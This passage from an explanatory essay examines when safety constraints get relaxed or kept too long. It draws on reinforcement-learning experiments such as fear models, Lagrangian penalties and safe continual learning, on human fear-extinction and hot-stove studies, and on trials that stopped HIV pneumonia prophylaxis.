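| Constraint based on the context, without a forecast | 2.74% | 10.91 | 16.33 |
| Forecast without the calibrated margin of error | 2.03% | 10.51 | 15.75 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 | 13.78 |

The fixed constraint kept the car farthest from other vehicles but allowed 32 times as many collisions as the full method. It was probably too cautious in some traffic and too lax in the rest. Good information about the context let the car drive closer to others, earn more reward and crash less often. These results come from only three random seeds in a simulator.

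The method's safety guarantee depends on how accurate the forecasts are. If the true conditions fall outside the margin of error at most 1% of the time, and each distance prediction is too optimistic at most 1% of the time, the chance of a violation in the next ten steps is at most 11%. Over 100 steps, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

Both methods suit traffic because conditions change often enough for a forecaster to learn the pattern, and a car can observe other vehicles without hitting them. The robot can likewise use a thermometer to detect when it is too warm for ice, so the operator could safely let it use the ramp on those days. But a builder may mend the gutter only once in the robot's lifetime, so a forecaster would have no pattern to learn.

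## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

Some learning algorithms drop a constraint after a clean record without anyone deciding to, unlike the operator who chooses to send the robot back down the ramp. An agent that stops encountering a danger can forget what it learned about it, and an algorithm that penalizes violations can lower the penalty because none have occurred. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly in simulators.

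### How an agent forgets a danger

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues showed in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first version 2016) how forgetting happens in a deep Q-network (DQN). A DQN is a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Each update trains the network on a small random batch from a *replay buffer*, a store of recent steps. Once the buffer is full, each new step replaces the oldest one.

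If the delivery robot learned this way, the buffer would at first contain its falls on the ice, which would keep the estimate for the ramp low. After the robot switched to the detour, every new step would be harmless, and the falls would eventually drop out of the buffer. The estimate for the ramp would then drift, because the same network weights produce the estimates for every route. Each update about another street would shift the ramp's estimate slightly, and no example of a fall would correct it. Machine-learning researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. An agent that kept a separate table entry for each state would not have this problem, but tables are impractical when there are very many states.

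A bigger buffer only delays the loss of danger states. Even if the agent samples from all its past experience, those states become a smaller and smaller share of the data. If a buffer of a million steps holds ten falls and each update draws 32 steps, about one update in 3,000 includes a fall.

Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. A player stands at a position between 0 and 1 on a hill that slopes up to the right. Each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus random noise, and the reward is the player's height. A player who goes past either end falls off, and the game ends. The solution is to move right when the player is below some threshold position and left when the player is above it. A DQN quickly finds a good policy, but with further training it collapses into always moving right, which takes a player from the middle of the hill over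 the edge in about 50 moves. The reward rises all the way to the edge, so safe experience alone makes the edge look like the best place to go.

The same pattern appeared in Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The DQN's failure rate levelled off above zero.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) shows how the size of the buffer determines when forgetting begins. The researchers trained simulated cars to park in four kinds of space, with 500,000 steps on each kind in turn. An agent with a buffer of a million steps could still park in perpendicular spaces after training moved on to diagonal ones, and only began to lose the skill around step 1.25 million. By then the buffer had discarded half of the perpendicular-parking steps, and the rest made up a quarter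 of its contents. An agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that discards its data after each update, lost the skill as soon as the task changed.

These cars forgot skills and the DQN forgot what to avoid, in both cases after the relevant examples had left the training data. The networks were large enough to hold all four skills, since agents that practised the four tasks in random order learned them about as well as agents trained on one task. Nolle and colleagues also tried elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the network weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. It reduced PPO's average loss of performance on those tasks from 0.90 to 0.76 at best.

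### Keeping the old examples

Lipton and colleagues' remedy for the DQN was a second network, the *fear model*, which estimates the chance that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It trains on two stores of examples, one of states that came shortly before a catastrophe and one of states that did not. The first store keeps every example, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. Each training batch draws equally from both stores, so dangerous states make up half of the fear model's training data however long ago the last catastrophe happened. When the algorithm calculates how much each action is worth, it subtracts the estimated danger multiplied by a *fear factor*.

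In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, when the fear model covered only the last few moves before a failure, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing, because the warning came too late to save the pole. Extending the range to 20 steps worked better. Replaying catastrophes more often, without a fear model, did not improve on the ordinary DQN. In Seaquest, an Atari game, the fear model raised the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same.

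The fear model prevents the agent from relaxing a constraint too early, but also makes the agent likely to keep an obsolete one. If a builder repaired the gutter, the danger store would still contain the first winter's falls. The safe store would gain no examples from the ramp, because the robot would still avoid it.

Lipton and colleagues prove that fear lowers the agent's average reward only slightly, but the proof also depends on the hazard staying where it is. If the best policy enters the danger zone on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of steps, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most the fear factor times $\varepsilon$. Once the ramp is repaired, the best policy goes through the old danger zone on 4% of trips. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a fear factor of 40, as in Adventure Seeker, the upper bound on the loss is then 1.6, which is more than the highest possible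 average reward.

### Pong and the shortage of examples

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, looked for the same problem in the video game Pong. They counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle entered a zone near the bottom of the screen. One agent's penalty for this was larger than any reward it could win in a game, so entering the zone was never worthwhile. The agent learned to avoid the zone most of the time but never stopped entering it completely.

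For another agent, a person watched the game and blocked every move into the zone. After about four hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking. This let Saunders and colleagues count the agent's attempted catastrophes without letting any happen. To find out why the attempts continued after the agent had mastered Pong, they made it always take its most probable action instead of sampling from its policy, and they switched off learning.

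| How the agent chose its actions | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, following the policy's probabilities | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.0001 | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| At random, following the policy's probabilities | 0 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Always the most probable action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With learning on, removing the randomness from the agent's choices made catastrophic attempts more frequent. Switching off learning reduced them with or without the randomness. This suggests that the learning updates, rather than random choices, caused the attempts. In the agent that had mastered the game, the probability of a catastrophic action kept varying between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3. The agent had to attempt a catastrophe occasionally to relearn that it was bad.

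This makes the record of an agent that is still learning hard to use, because the rule of three assumes a fixed violation probability. A period without violations when the probability was near $10^{-9}$ puts no bound on the probability after more training, because the agent will then have a different policy. Freezing the policy makes its record meaningful again, but the engineer has to freeze it when the violation probability is low, since a copy saved when the probability was 0.3 would keep it at 0.3.

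The Pong experiment also shows how caution reduces the supply of evidence. The time a person needs to collect enough examples for the classifier is

$$\text{seconds per observation} \times \text{observations per catastrophe} \times \text{catastrophes needed}.$$

The person took 0.8 seconds per observation, and the classifier needed 120 examples of catastrophes. An untrained agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, so collecting the examples took $0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 16{,}000$ seconds, or just over four hours. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take 110 days.

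The zone was just as dangerous for the cautious agent as for the beginner, and only the exposure rate had changed, by a factor of about 600. An engineer who wants to train a safeguard on real examples should therefore collect them before the agent becomes cautious. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that explore aggressively at the start, or training an agent in simulation to seek out catastrophes.

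In Pong, the classifier kept working regardless of what the agent forgot. It also blocked every catastrophe that several other agents would have caused, including one agent that earlier training had rewarded for entering the zone. A constraint held outside the learner stays in place when the learner's data change, unless someone removes it.

### A penalty that falls when nothing goes wrong

The training method that lowered the price $\lambda$ of a fall until the ramp looked attractive again is called a Lagrangian method, after the mathematical technique it uses. Its full update also keeps the price from going below zero:

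$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

Suppose the limit $d$ is 25, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.01, and the agent has become so cautious that its expected cost $J_c$ is zero. Each update then lowers the Lagrange multiplier by 0.25. A multiplier of 5 reaches zero after 20 updates, and from then on the agent trains on reward alone.

The Lagrange multiplier is in effect a running total of how far costs have been above or below the limit. Over the 20 clean updates, cost was below the limit by a total of $20 \times 25 = 500$ units, so it must exceed the limit by a total of 500 units to bring the multiplier back to 5. If the agent's cost jumped to 50, this would take another 20 updates, all of them in violation. The calculation is the same whether $J_c$ is zero because the hazard has gone or because the agent is avoiding it.

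*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents it as a feature of the method that the Lagrange multiplier, the weight given to the constraint, falls when the policy is safely conservative, because this lets the agent earn more reward. It also warns that the multiplier can oscillate. If the multiplier adjusts too slowly, the agent breaks the limit, and if it adjusts too strongly, the agent becomes overcautious. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle in methods that set a separate multiplier for each state, and adds a quadratic penalty for violations to dampen the oscillation.

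Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explained the cycle using control theory in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. An *integral controller* responds only to the running total of past errors, and a badly tuned one swings back and forth. In one of their experiments, the constrained quantity and the penalty weight rose and fell throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. The penalty weight was therefore lowest just as the constrained quantity was climbing through its limit, when a high penalty was most needed.

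PID (proportional, integral and derivative) control, which engineers use in many machines, adds two terms to the update. One responds to the present error and the other to how fast the cost is changing. In the same experiment, PID control damped the oscillation and kept costs close to the limit.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to estimate the combined effect of noise and policy changes on the cost and correct for it. The method also tightens the limit gradually at the start of training. The table shows how often agents violated the limit during training on two simulated driving tasks. TRPO is an older relative of PPO.

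| Learning algorithm and task | Standard price update | With PID | With ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing an object | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, racing to a goal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, pushing an object | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, racing to a goal | 64% | 49% | 34% |

These rates include the start of training, before the agents had learned to be safe, so they overstate how often an agent violated the limit again after a period without violations. Still, even with the best method, the agent violated the limit during more than a quarter of training.

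Researchers disagree about how much PID control helps. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of benchmark tasks, found that it made agents enter strongly unsafe territory less often. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference from the standard method, even after a lot of tuning. On one driving task, PID control lowered the average cost from 16.7 to 13.7, but the cost exceeded in only 1% of episodes rose from 64 to 83.

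These remedies don't keep the penalty on violations from falling during a clean record. Zhang and colleagues say that the penalty can relax when costs fall well below the limit, to allow more exploration. In PID control, the term for the present error lowers the penalty as soon as the cost drops below the limit. The same term also raises the penalty sooner once violations begin, so the delivery robot would fall fewer times after it returned to the ramp, but the first fall would not be prevented.

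A method can also respond to violations only after they happen. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the policy is held fixed and the algorithm solves exactly for the best penalty weight, the weight stays at zero while the average cost is within the limit and jumps once the cost exceeds it. An engineer could prevent this by setting a minimum weight high enough to keep the agent away from the hazard, but the agent would then stay away even after the hazard had gone.

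### When the task changes but the limit does not

An agent can also stop obeying a constraint when it has to adapt to an unrelated change. Coursey and colleagues tested this with three simulated robots. A two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" had to run as fast as they could without exceeding a speed limit, while the researchers removed and restored legs every million steps. A robotic arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug, then repeat all three tasks. The speed limits and the rule about the mug stayed the same throughout.

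They compared eight methods:

- **Standard learning:** PPO, with no protection against violations or forgetting.
- **Safe learning:** constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each update to policies it predicts will stay within the limit, and PPO with a price on violations, with and without PID control.
- **Protection against forgetting:** PPO with EWC, and PPO with a store of old experience.
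- **Both combined:** Safe EWC, which adds EWC and subtracts five times the cost from the reward, and Cost-Fisher EWC, which protects network weights less if they were important in costly situations.

In the table, forgetting is the drop in reward when a task returns, as a share of the reward gained by learning it. The cheetah's cost is the number of steps above the speed limit, and the arm's cost is the mug's total tilt.

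| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO with a price | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 55,758 |
| PPO with a price and PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| PPO with old experience | 505 | 0.17 | 667 | not run | not run |
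| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 126,259 |

CPO cut the cheetah's violations by 93% compared with PPO, but each time a task returned, it had lost more than half of what it had learned. EWC barely reduced the violations, because it protects whatever the agent has learned, including running too fast. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), a smaller study by the same group, had already found both problems.

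The conflict doesn't always arise. On the cheetah, PPO with PID control forgot no more than ordinary PPO and had less than a tenth of its constraint cost. Safe EWC had the fewest violations there and forgot little, but its reward was 22% below PPO's. On the arm, Safe EWC completed only 14% of the tasks.

Some of the low costs come from agents that hardly did anything. The arm with PID control had the lowest cost but succeeded 1% of the time. The cheetah that trained on old experience stayed under the speed limit largely because it never learned to run fast. Like a robot that never uses the ramp, these agents provide little evidence about whether they would obey the constraint while doing the job properly. The comparison for the arm is also noisy, since the standard deviation of the cost is larger than the average for every method except Safe EWC.

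The task changes are more informative. CPO's violations jumped between the faucet and button tasks, and jumped again when the arm later returned to the button, even though it had already learned to push the button without tipping the mug. Safe EWC had no such spikes, but it rarely completed the task, so it is hard to tell how much of this came from retaining what it had learned about the mug.

A test by Coursey and colleagues suggests how a constraint can be present in the code and have no effect. They moved Safe EWC's penalty from the reward to the *loss*, the quantity that training minimises. The cheetah's cost rose from 393 to 6,423, and the reward, forgetting and cost were all identical to those of PPO with EWC, which has no safety penalty. They thought the penalty might have been too weak compared with the other terms, but given the identical results, the likely explanation is that the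 algorithm added the cost as a fixed number. Training adjusts weights according to how changing them would change the loss, so adding a fixed number to the loss does not affect the adjustments.

### Lowering a safeguard on a schedule

Engineers sometimes start a learning agent under the control of a trusted program and hand over gradually. At each step, the machine carries out a blend of two actions:

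$$a = (1-w)\,a_{\text{learned}} + w\,a_{\text{safe}}$$

The weight $w$ divides control between a trusted controller, which has full control at $w = 1$, and the learner, which has full control at $w = 0$. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of setting $w$ in an earlier method, AdaLam. Starting with $w$ close to 1 kept the machines safe, but violations became frequent when $w$ was then lowered on a schedule. In the more complex tasks, the violations also produced so much uninformative data that the agent could not learn to avoid them.

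The clean record from the start of training was mostly due to the trusted controller, so it showed that the controller could keep the machine safe but gave little evidence that the learner could. The schedule depended on elapsed time, not on how the learner would behave on its own.

Cao and colleagues' own method, AutoSafe, sets $w$ according to how close the machine is to the edge of its safe region. If $m$ is the remaining safety margin, from 1 well inside the region to 0 at the edge, then

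$$w = \frac{e^{p(1-m)} - 1}{e^{p} - 1},$$

where the agent learns the value of $p$, which sets how sharply $w$ rises near the edge. With $p = 5$, the trusted controller has a weight of 0.4% when 90% of the margin remains, 8% at half, and 60% at a tenth. At the edge it takes over completely.

In the main comparison, AutoSafe had no violations in any of four simulated tasks. AdaLam, set here to adjust $w$ to improve performance, averaged 961 violations with a walking robot and about 47,000 with a simulated quadrotor drone, although the drone's results varied enormously between runs. AutoSafe avoided violations partly because it handed over control before the machine reached the true edge of the region from which the trusted controller could recover. Without that margin, it averaged one violation on each of the two harder tasks.

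AutoSafe also gave its trusted controller less weight as the agent learned on a physical cart-pole. But the weight still rises whenever the machine nears the safety boundary, however few violations the agent has committed. AutoSafe needs a model of how the machine moves and a boundary that someone has worked out beforehand. If the hazard behind that boundary had since disappeared, the controller would still keep the machine away from the boundary.

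### Removing the hazard

The cliff, the forbidden zone in Pong, the speed limits and the coffee mug stay in place throughout these experiments. The results therefore show how agents relax a constraint too early, but not whether they would relax it any sooner if the hazard had gone.

Adventure Seeker could be adapted to test this. An experimenter could train an agent until it avoids the edge, then make two copies of the game and put a wall at the edge in one of them, so that the player can no longer fall. A copy of the agent would continue training in each game, with the same random numbers. Until one of the agents reaches the edge, both receive the same data, make the same updates and take the same actions. If the agent forgets the cliff, it will therefore return to the edge at the same moment in both games, falling in one and hitting the wall in the other. An observer who saw only the game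 with the wall might think the agent had worked out that the danger was gone.

The same applies to an agent whose penalty for violations has fallen to zero. An agent with a fear model would probably stay away from the edge in both games. To respond differently, an agent needs to observe something that depends on the hazard before it reaches the hazard. LILAC+ does this by reading traffic conditions from the simulator. A more useful benchmark would provide such a signal, remove the hazard in half of the runs, and measure how often agents return to the edge in each half.

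## Experiments with people who can avoid a danger

The reinforcement-learning experiments left the hazard in place throughout, but psychologists have removed it in experiments with people. In a typical study, a participant wearing electrodes learns that a signal on a screen means an electric shock is coming, and that pressing a button prevents it. Later the researchers stop the shocks without announcing it. Here the shock is the violation and pressing the button is the cautious policy. A signal counts as an exposure only if the participant doesn't press the button.

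### "No shock came because I pressed"

In *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009) ran the test closest to the case of the ramp. They paired a neutral signal with shocks and taught participants to press a button to avoid the shocks. They then stopped the shocks but kept showing the signal. During this period, one group could still press the button and a control group could not. Finally, both groups saw the signal with no button available.

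The researchers measured fear by asking participants to rate how strongly they expected a shock and by recording skin conductance, which rises when a person is tense and sweats slightly. Both measures had fallen in the control group. Psychologists call this *extinction*, the fading of a learned fear when the signal keeps appearing and nothing bad follows. The group that had been able to press still gave high ratings and had strong skin responses, which Lovibond and colleagues call *protection from extinction*.

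Shocks had stopped for both groups, but only the control group had experienced the signal without protection. A participant who pressed and felt nothing could reasonably conclude that the press had prevented a shock, since pressing had worked throughout the training. Pressing leads to no shock whether or not the signal is still dangerous. For someone who always presses, the absence of a shock therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, as it does for the robot on its detour, and even a perfect Bayesian would have continued to expect shocks.

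Extinction can be disrupted even when the person does nothing. Lovibond, Davis and O'Flaherty, in *Protection from extinction in human fear conditioning*, disrupted it by adding a second signal that meant no shock was coming. *Images of social support reminders, but not learned safety signals* explains such results through error correction. People learn when an outcome differs from what they expected, so someone who already expects no shock has no error to correct when none comes.

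Wong and Pittig (2021), in *A dimensional measure of safety behavior*, replicated the effect with a slider instead of a button. At a setting of 70%, a shock that was due came only 30% of the time. After the shocks had stopped, the danger signal appeared twelve more times with the slider and then four times without it. They compared how strongly people expected a shock after the danger signal and after a harmless one. Among 49 people who gained nothing by avoiding less, the difference grew by about 45 points on a 100-point scale once the slider was removed.

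The slider settings also make it possible to calculate how much each participant could have learned. The table assumes that before the change, an unavoided danger signal always led to a shock, as it did in training, and that the participant started out believing there was a 50% chance that the shocks had stopped.

| Slider setting | Chance of a shock per trial if shocks continue | Chance of twelve trials without a shock if shocks continue | Probability that the shocks have stopped |
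|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 1.4% | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 28% | 78% |
| 95% | 5% | 54% | 65% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Someone who lowered the slider to 70% would have learned almost everything, at the risk of three or four shocks if the danger was still there. The participants' ratings followed the same pattern, though less steeply. For every 10 extra points of avoidance at the end of the shock-free trials, participants rated the two signals about 2.3 points further apart once the slider was gone.

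Another 49 people could earn up to 4 cents a trial by avoiding less. They avoided less, and their expectation of a shock fell faster while the slider was still available. Their expectation rebounded afterwards by about 11 points less than the first group's, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

Precautions that make a harm less severe leave more room for learning than precautions that prevent it, because a person who expects a weaker shock can still notice that none arrives. In *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* (2018), actions that ruled out the harm prevented extinction in two experiments, while actions that only reduced its severity prevented extinction in only some participants.

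The evidence is more consistent for what people say they expect than for their bodily responses. Wong and Pittig found no reliable rebound in skin conductance. But *Escape the bear and fall to the lion* (Morriss, Chapman and colleagues, 2018) found that, among 53 people, those who had avoided more showed a larger difference in skin conductance between threat and safety signals during extinction, when they could no longer avoid.

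### Avoidance that comes back

Exposure does not always end avoidance. In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, Vervliet and Indekeu (2015) ran two experiments with 20 people each. A desk lamp in a picture turned blue before a shock and yellow when none was coming, and clicking a red button cancelled the shock. Danger ratings fell as people learned to click. When the researchers took away the button and stopped the shocks, ratings for the blue lamp jumped, then fell gradually over eight or twelve trials.

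When the button came back, people began clicking at the blue lamp again, but less often than before, even though the shocks had not returned. When the button disappeared a second time, the danger ratings rose above their level at the end of the shock-free trials. In the second experiment, the button stayed on the screen and the researchers told people not to click it. This instruction reduced later clicking more than removing the button did.

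These participants had the exposures that the pressing group in the 2009 experiment lacked, and they still went back to the old policy. Vervliet and Indekeu suggest that people may have learned only that the blue lamp was harmless while there was no button. Because the button cancelled shocks, its return could also have made people think that shocks were about to resume. Some fear also remained, as people still rated the blue lamp as more dangerous than the yellow one at the end of the shock-free trials. Clicking carried no penalty, so a slight doubt was reason enough to do it.

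Avoidance may return even when it requires a sacrifice. Vervliet and Indekeu describe an earlier experiment in which hungry rats went back to a safe platform after their fear had faded completely, although standing there meant giving up food.

A precaution can also sustain fear of something that was never dangerous. In *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs* by van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues (2022), 34 students could press a button when they saw a signal that had never been followed by a shock, and 34 others saw the same signal without a button. Expectation of a shock fell among the students without the button and stayed the same among those with it. The researchers then pooled these data with data from two earlier studies, for a total of 213 people. About a quarter of those who had pressed the button expected a shock more than before, compared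 with almost none of the others.

That quarter seem to have taken their own precaution as evidence of danger, a mistake that the participants in the 2009 experiment did not need to make. This finding is less secure than the others because van Dis and colleagues excluded 32 of the 100 students they tested, and the difference between the groups' changes over time disappears when those students are included.

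### The hot stove effect

The signals in most of these experiments really were dangerous at first, but people can also avoid something that was never as bad as it seemed. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. People who overrate an option keep choosing it and discover their mistake, but people who underrate it stop choosing it and so don't get the experience that would correct them.

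Suppose 100 people each discover a shortcut. Nine times in ten it saves four minutes, and one time in ten they slip and lose sixteen, so on average it saves two minutes a trip. Each person keeps a running total and gives up the shortcut for good if the total drops below zero. A slip on any of the first four trips is enough to do that, so about 34% of them ($1 - 0.9^4$) abandon a good shortcut within four trips. Those who slipped on the first trip go on believing that the shortcut loses them sixteen minutes every time.

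Now suppose the short cut is bad: people slip on four trips in ten and lose an average of four minutes a trip by taking it. About 22 of the 100 people get through three trips without a slip and conclude that the short cut is good. But they keep using it, so they slip later and learn that they were wrong.

Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, say this simple version of the effect has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. They found a related effect in an online game with 101 players. The players visited beehives whose bees differed in four features, such as stripes or the number of legs. Harvesting honey earned 2 cents if the bees were friendly and lost 10 cents if they were dangerous, and skipping a hive earned nothing. Of the 16 varieties of bee, the four with a particular combination of two features were dangerous. One group learned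 what each skipped hive would have paid, while the other learned only from the hives it harvested.

In a final test without feedback, the fully informed group chose correctly 81.5% of the time, and the players who had learned only from their own harvests did so 71.5% of the time. They also thought that 35.8% of hives were dangerous, against 28.2% in the informed group, though this difference was only marginally significant. The players who learned only from their own harvests were more likely to follow a rule based on a single feature, such as avoiding all striped bees when only striped bees with six legs were dangerous. A player who follows such a rule avoids a third of the friendly varieties and never learns that they are friendly.

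Rich and Gureckis also simulated the game with a learner that saw only the results of its own harvests, and it fell into the same trap. The learner avoided the trap when it received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen hives. The cause was therefore a lack of experience with the hives it had learned to avoid, rather than too little experience overall. Age may also matter. In a task with a similar trap, *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* found that young children explored more than adults and learned the true structure better.

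The bias also arises when people merely try a disappointing option less often. In an example from *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, an option's payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if those two payoffs average above zero and once more otherwise. The learner's final estimate averages −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time.

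The bias arises because more payoffs follow a good start than a bad one, and so dilute it more. If the first two payoffs average +1 and ten more follow, the expected final estimate is $2/12$, or 0.17. If the first two average −1 and only one more follows, the expected estimate is $-2/3$, or −0.67. The bias shrinks as samples accumulate, but this takes a long time for a learner who rarely tries the option.

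Bayesian learners take the sample size into account, and their estimates have no bias on average. But when payoffs and prior are both normally distributed, most of these learners still end up with estimates below the prior average. Those with a bad first impression take few further samples and mostly keep it, while those with a good one take many more, and some of them change their minds.

### When avoiding is cheap

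People who keep pressing the button are not necessarily making a bad decision. Clicking has no downside and a shock is unpleasant, so clicking makes sense whenever there is any chance of a shock. Gorman and colleagues (2023) give the seatbelt as an example of a precaution that is adaptive when the threat is real, and a driver who has gone thirty years without a crash is right to keep wearing one. Protection from extinction leaves people with an outdated belief, but acting on it can still be the best choice when the precaution is easy and the harm severe. People can also cut back when avoiding costs them money, as the participants who faced that cost showed.

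This defence weakens as people give up more to avoid the danger. The review *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* describes patients with anxiety disorders who keep avoiding things that are no longer a threat, even when they give up a lot to do so. It suggests that avoidance has become a habit by then, so patients no longer weigh safety against other goals, but it calls this explanation speculative. Precautions can also increase worry. Van Dis and colleagues cite studies in which students who washed and disinfected their hands repeatedly for a week became more concerned about contamination.

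Therapists therefore often ask patients to face a feared situation without their usual precautions. But dropping every precaution at once may not be best. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* cites reports that patients are more willing to undergo this kind of treatment if they can rely on some safety behaviours.

### People and learning algorithms

The people in these experiments had stopped collecting exposures, so their belief about the signal stayed roughly the same and they kept a constraint too long. The deep Q-network that forgot the cliff had also stopped collecting exposures, but its estimate drifted as it trained on other situations, and it dropped a constraint too soon.

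Denrell and March found that learners choose risky options more readily when they adapt slowly or imprecisely, or remember their experience less reliably. Poor memory therefore partly protects learners from the hot stove effect, but it also makes them more likely to persist with options that really are bad, and the network's return to the cliff is an extreme case of this.

The comparison has limits. Most participants were students, the shocks were uncomfortable rather than painful, and a single session can't show how much people forget over several years. The researchers also often told participants what the button did, which gave them an explanation for the missing shocks that a deep Q-network doesn't have.

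Some artificial agents don't forget either. The language models in Nakayashiki's experiment mostly kept following a ban that a newer record had withdrawn, because the ban was still in their written memory. A delivery robot that read about its old falls in a permanent log would probably behave like the people who kept pressing. A robot that stored them only in its network weights could behave like the agent at the cliff, even if both robots had the same experience of the same ramp.

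## What happened when safeguards were relaxed in the field

Doctors, vaccination programmes and software developers also have to decide when a precaution is no longer needed. They can't observe the same situation both with and without the hazard, but some of them kept careful records of what happened after they relaxed a safeguard and people were exposed to whatever it had kept away.

### Stopping a drug that prevented pneumonia

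HIV destroys CD4 cells, which help direct the immune response. When a patient has fewer than 200 of them per cubic millimetre of blood, a fungus called *Pneumocystis carinii* can cause severe pneumonia. Without preventive treatment, about 20 cases occur per 100 such patients each year. Doctors therefore prescribed preventive drugs, although the most common one causes side effects in up to half of patients.

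In the late 1990s, new combinations of HIV drugs raised CD4 counts sharply. Doctors didn't know whether the new cells worked, because the early gains seemed to be mostly copies of a few existing cells. Guidelines based the prescription of preventive drugs on a patient's lowest recorded count, so patients could never stop taking them, however well they recovered.

The drug prevents pneumonia whether or not the immune system has recovered, so more years without pneumonia on the drug would not have shown whether patients still needed it. Furrer, Egger and colleagues (1999), in *Discontinuation of Primary Prophylaxis against Pneumocystis carinii Pneumonia in HIV-1–Infected Adults*, stopped the drug in 262 Swiss patients and watched for pneumonia. Lopez Bernaldo de Quiros, Miro and colleagues (2001), in *A Randomized Trial of the Discontinuation of Primary and Secondary Prophylaxis*, randomly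 assigned Spanish patients to stop or continue the drug. They also included people who had already had the pneumonia, whose risk is much higher.

| Group | Patients | Person-years | Cases | 95% upper bound per 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss, stopped, no earlier episode | 262 | 238 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Spanish, stopped, no earlier episode | 240 | 388 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Spanish, continued, no earlier episode | 234 | 371 | 0 | 0.89 |
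| Spanish, stopped, earlier episode | 60 | 65 | 0 | 4.57 |
| Spanish, continued, earlier episode | 53 | 58 | 0 | 5.19 |

The patients who stopped and those who continued have almost the same records, but only those who stopped provide evidence of recovery. In an earlier Swiss trial, patients with similarly low counts and no preventive drug had 27 cases per 100 person-years. At that rate, the 262 patients who stopped would have had about 64 cases. Even at 6.1 per 100, the rate among Swiss patients with low counts in the early 1990s, they would have had about 15, and the chance of seeing no cases would be about one in two million. The Spanish trial's planners had assumed that at least 60% of the patients with an earlier episode who stopped would fall ill within a year.

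The trials support the claim that the probability of a violation is small, which was all the doctors needed, but the fungus was still present. In the early 1990s, Swiss patients with moderate counts of 200 to 500 developed the pneumonia at a rate of 1.1 per 100 person-years. At that rate, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no cases in 238 person-years.

The doctors also had evidence of recovery before they stopped the drug, because both studies admitted only patients whose CD4 counts had stayed at 200 or more for about three months. A CD4 count can show recovery while the patient is still taking the drug, just as a camera can show that the ramp is free of ice while the robot takes the detour. The doctors kept measuring the counts every three months and restarted the drug if a count fell too low, which happened to seven of the Swiss patients and nine of the Spanish patients without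 an earlier episode.

Missed diagnoses could also have produced a clean record. In the main Spanish comparison, six patients caught other kinds of pneumonia, and laboratory tests ruled out the fungus each time. The count of zero leaves out one patient who was assigned to continue the drug, dropped out of the study and then caught the fungal pneumonia.

The results don't extend to patients whose counts remain low. The Spanish patients who stopped the drug and had no earlier episode spent only about ten person-years with counts below 200, and their doctors put them back on the drug during that time. Lopez Bernaldo de Quiros and colleagues also note that nearly all their patients were taking a protease inhibitor, a type of HIV drug that may itself act against the fungus. Part of the clean record may therefore be due to a safeguard that was still in place, so the researchers advise caution with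 patients on other HIV drugs.

### How long polio can stay silent

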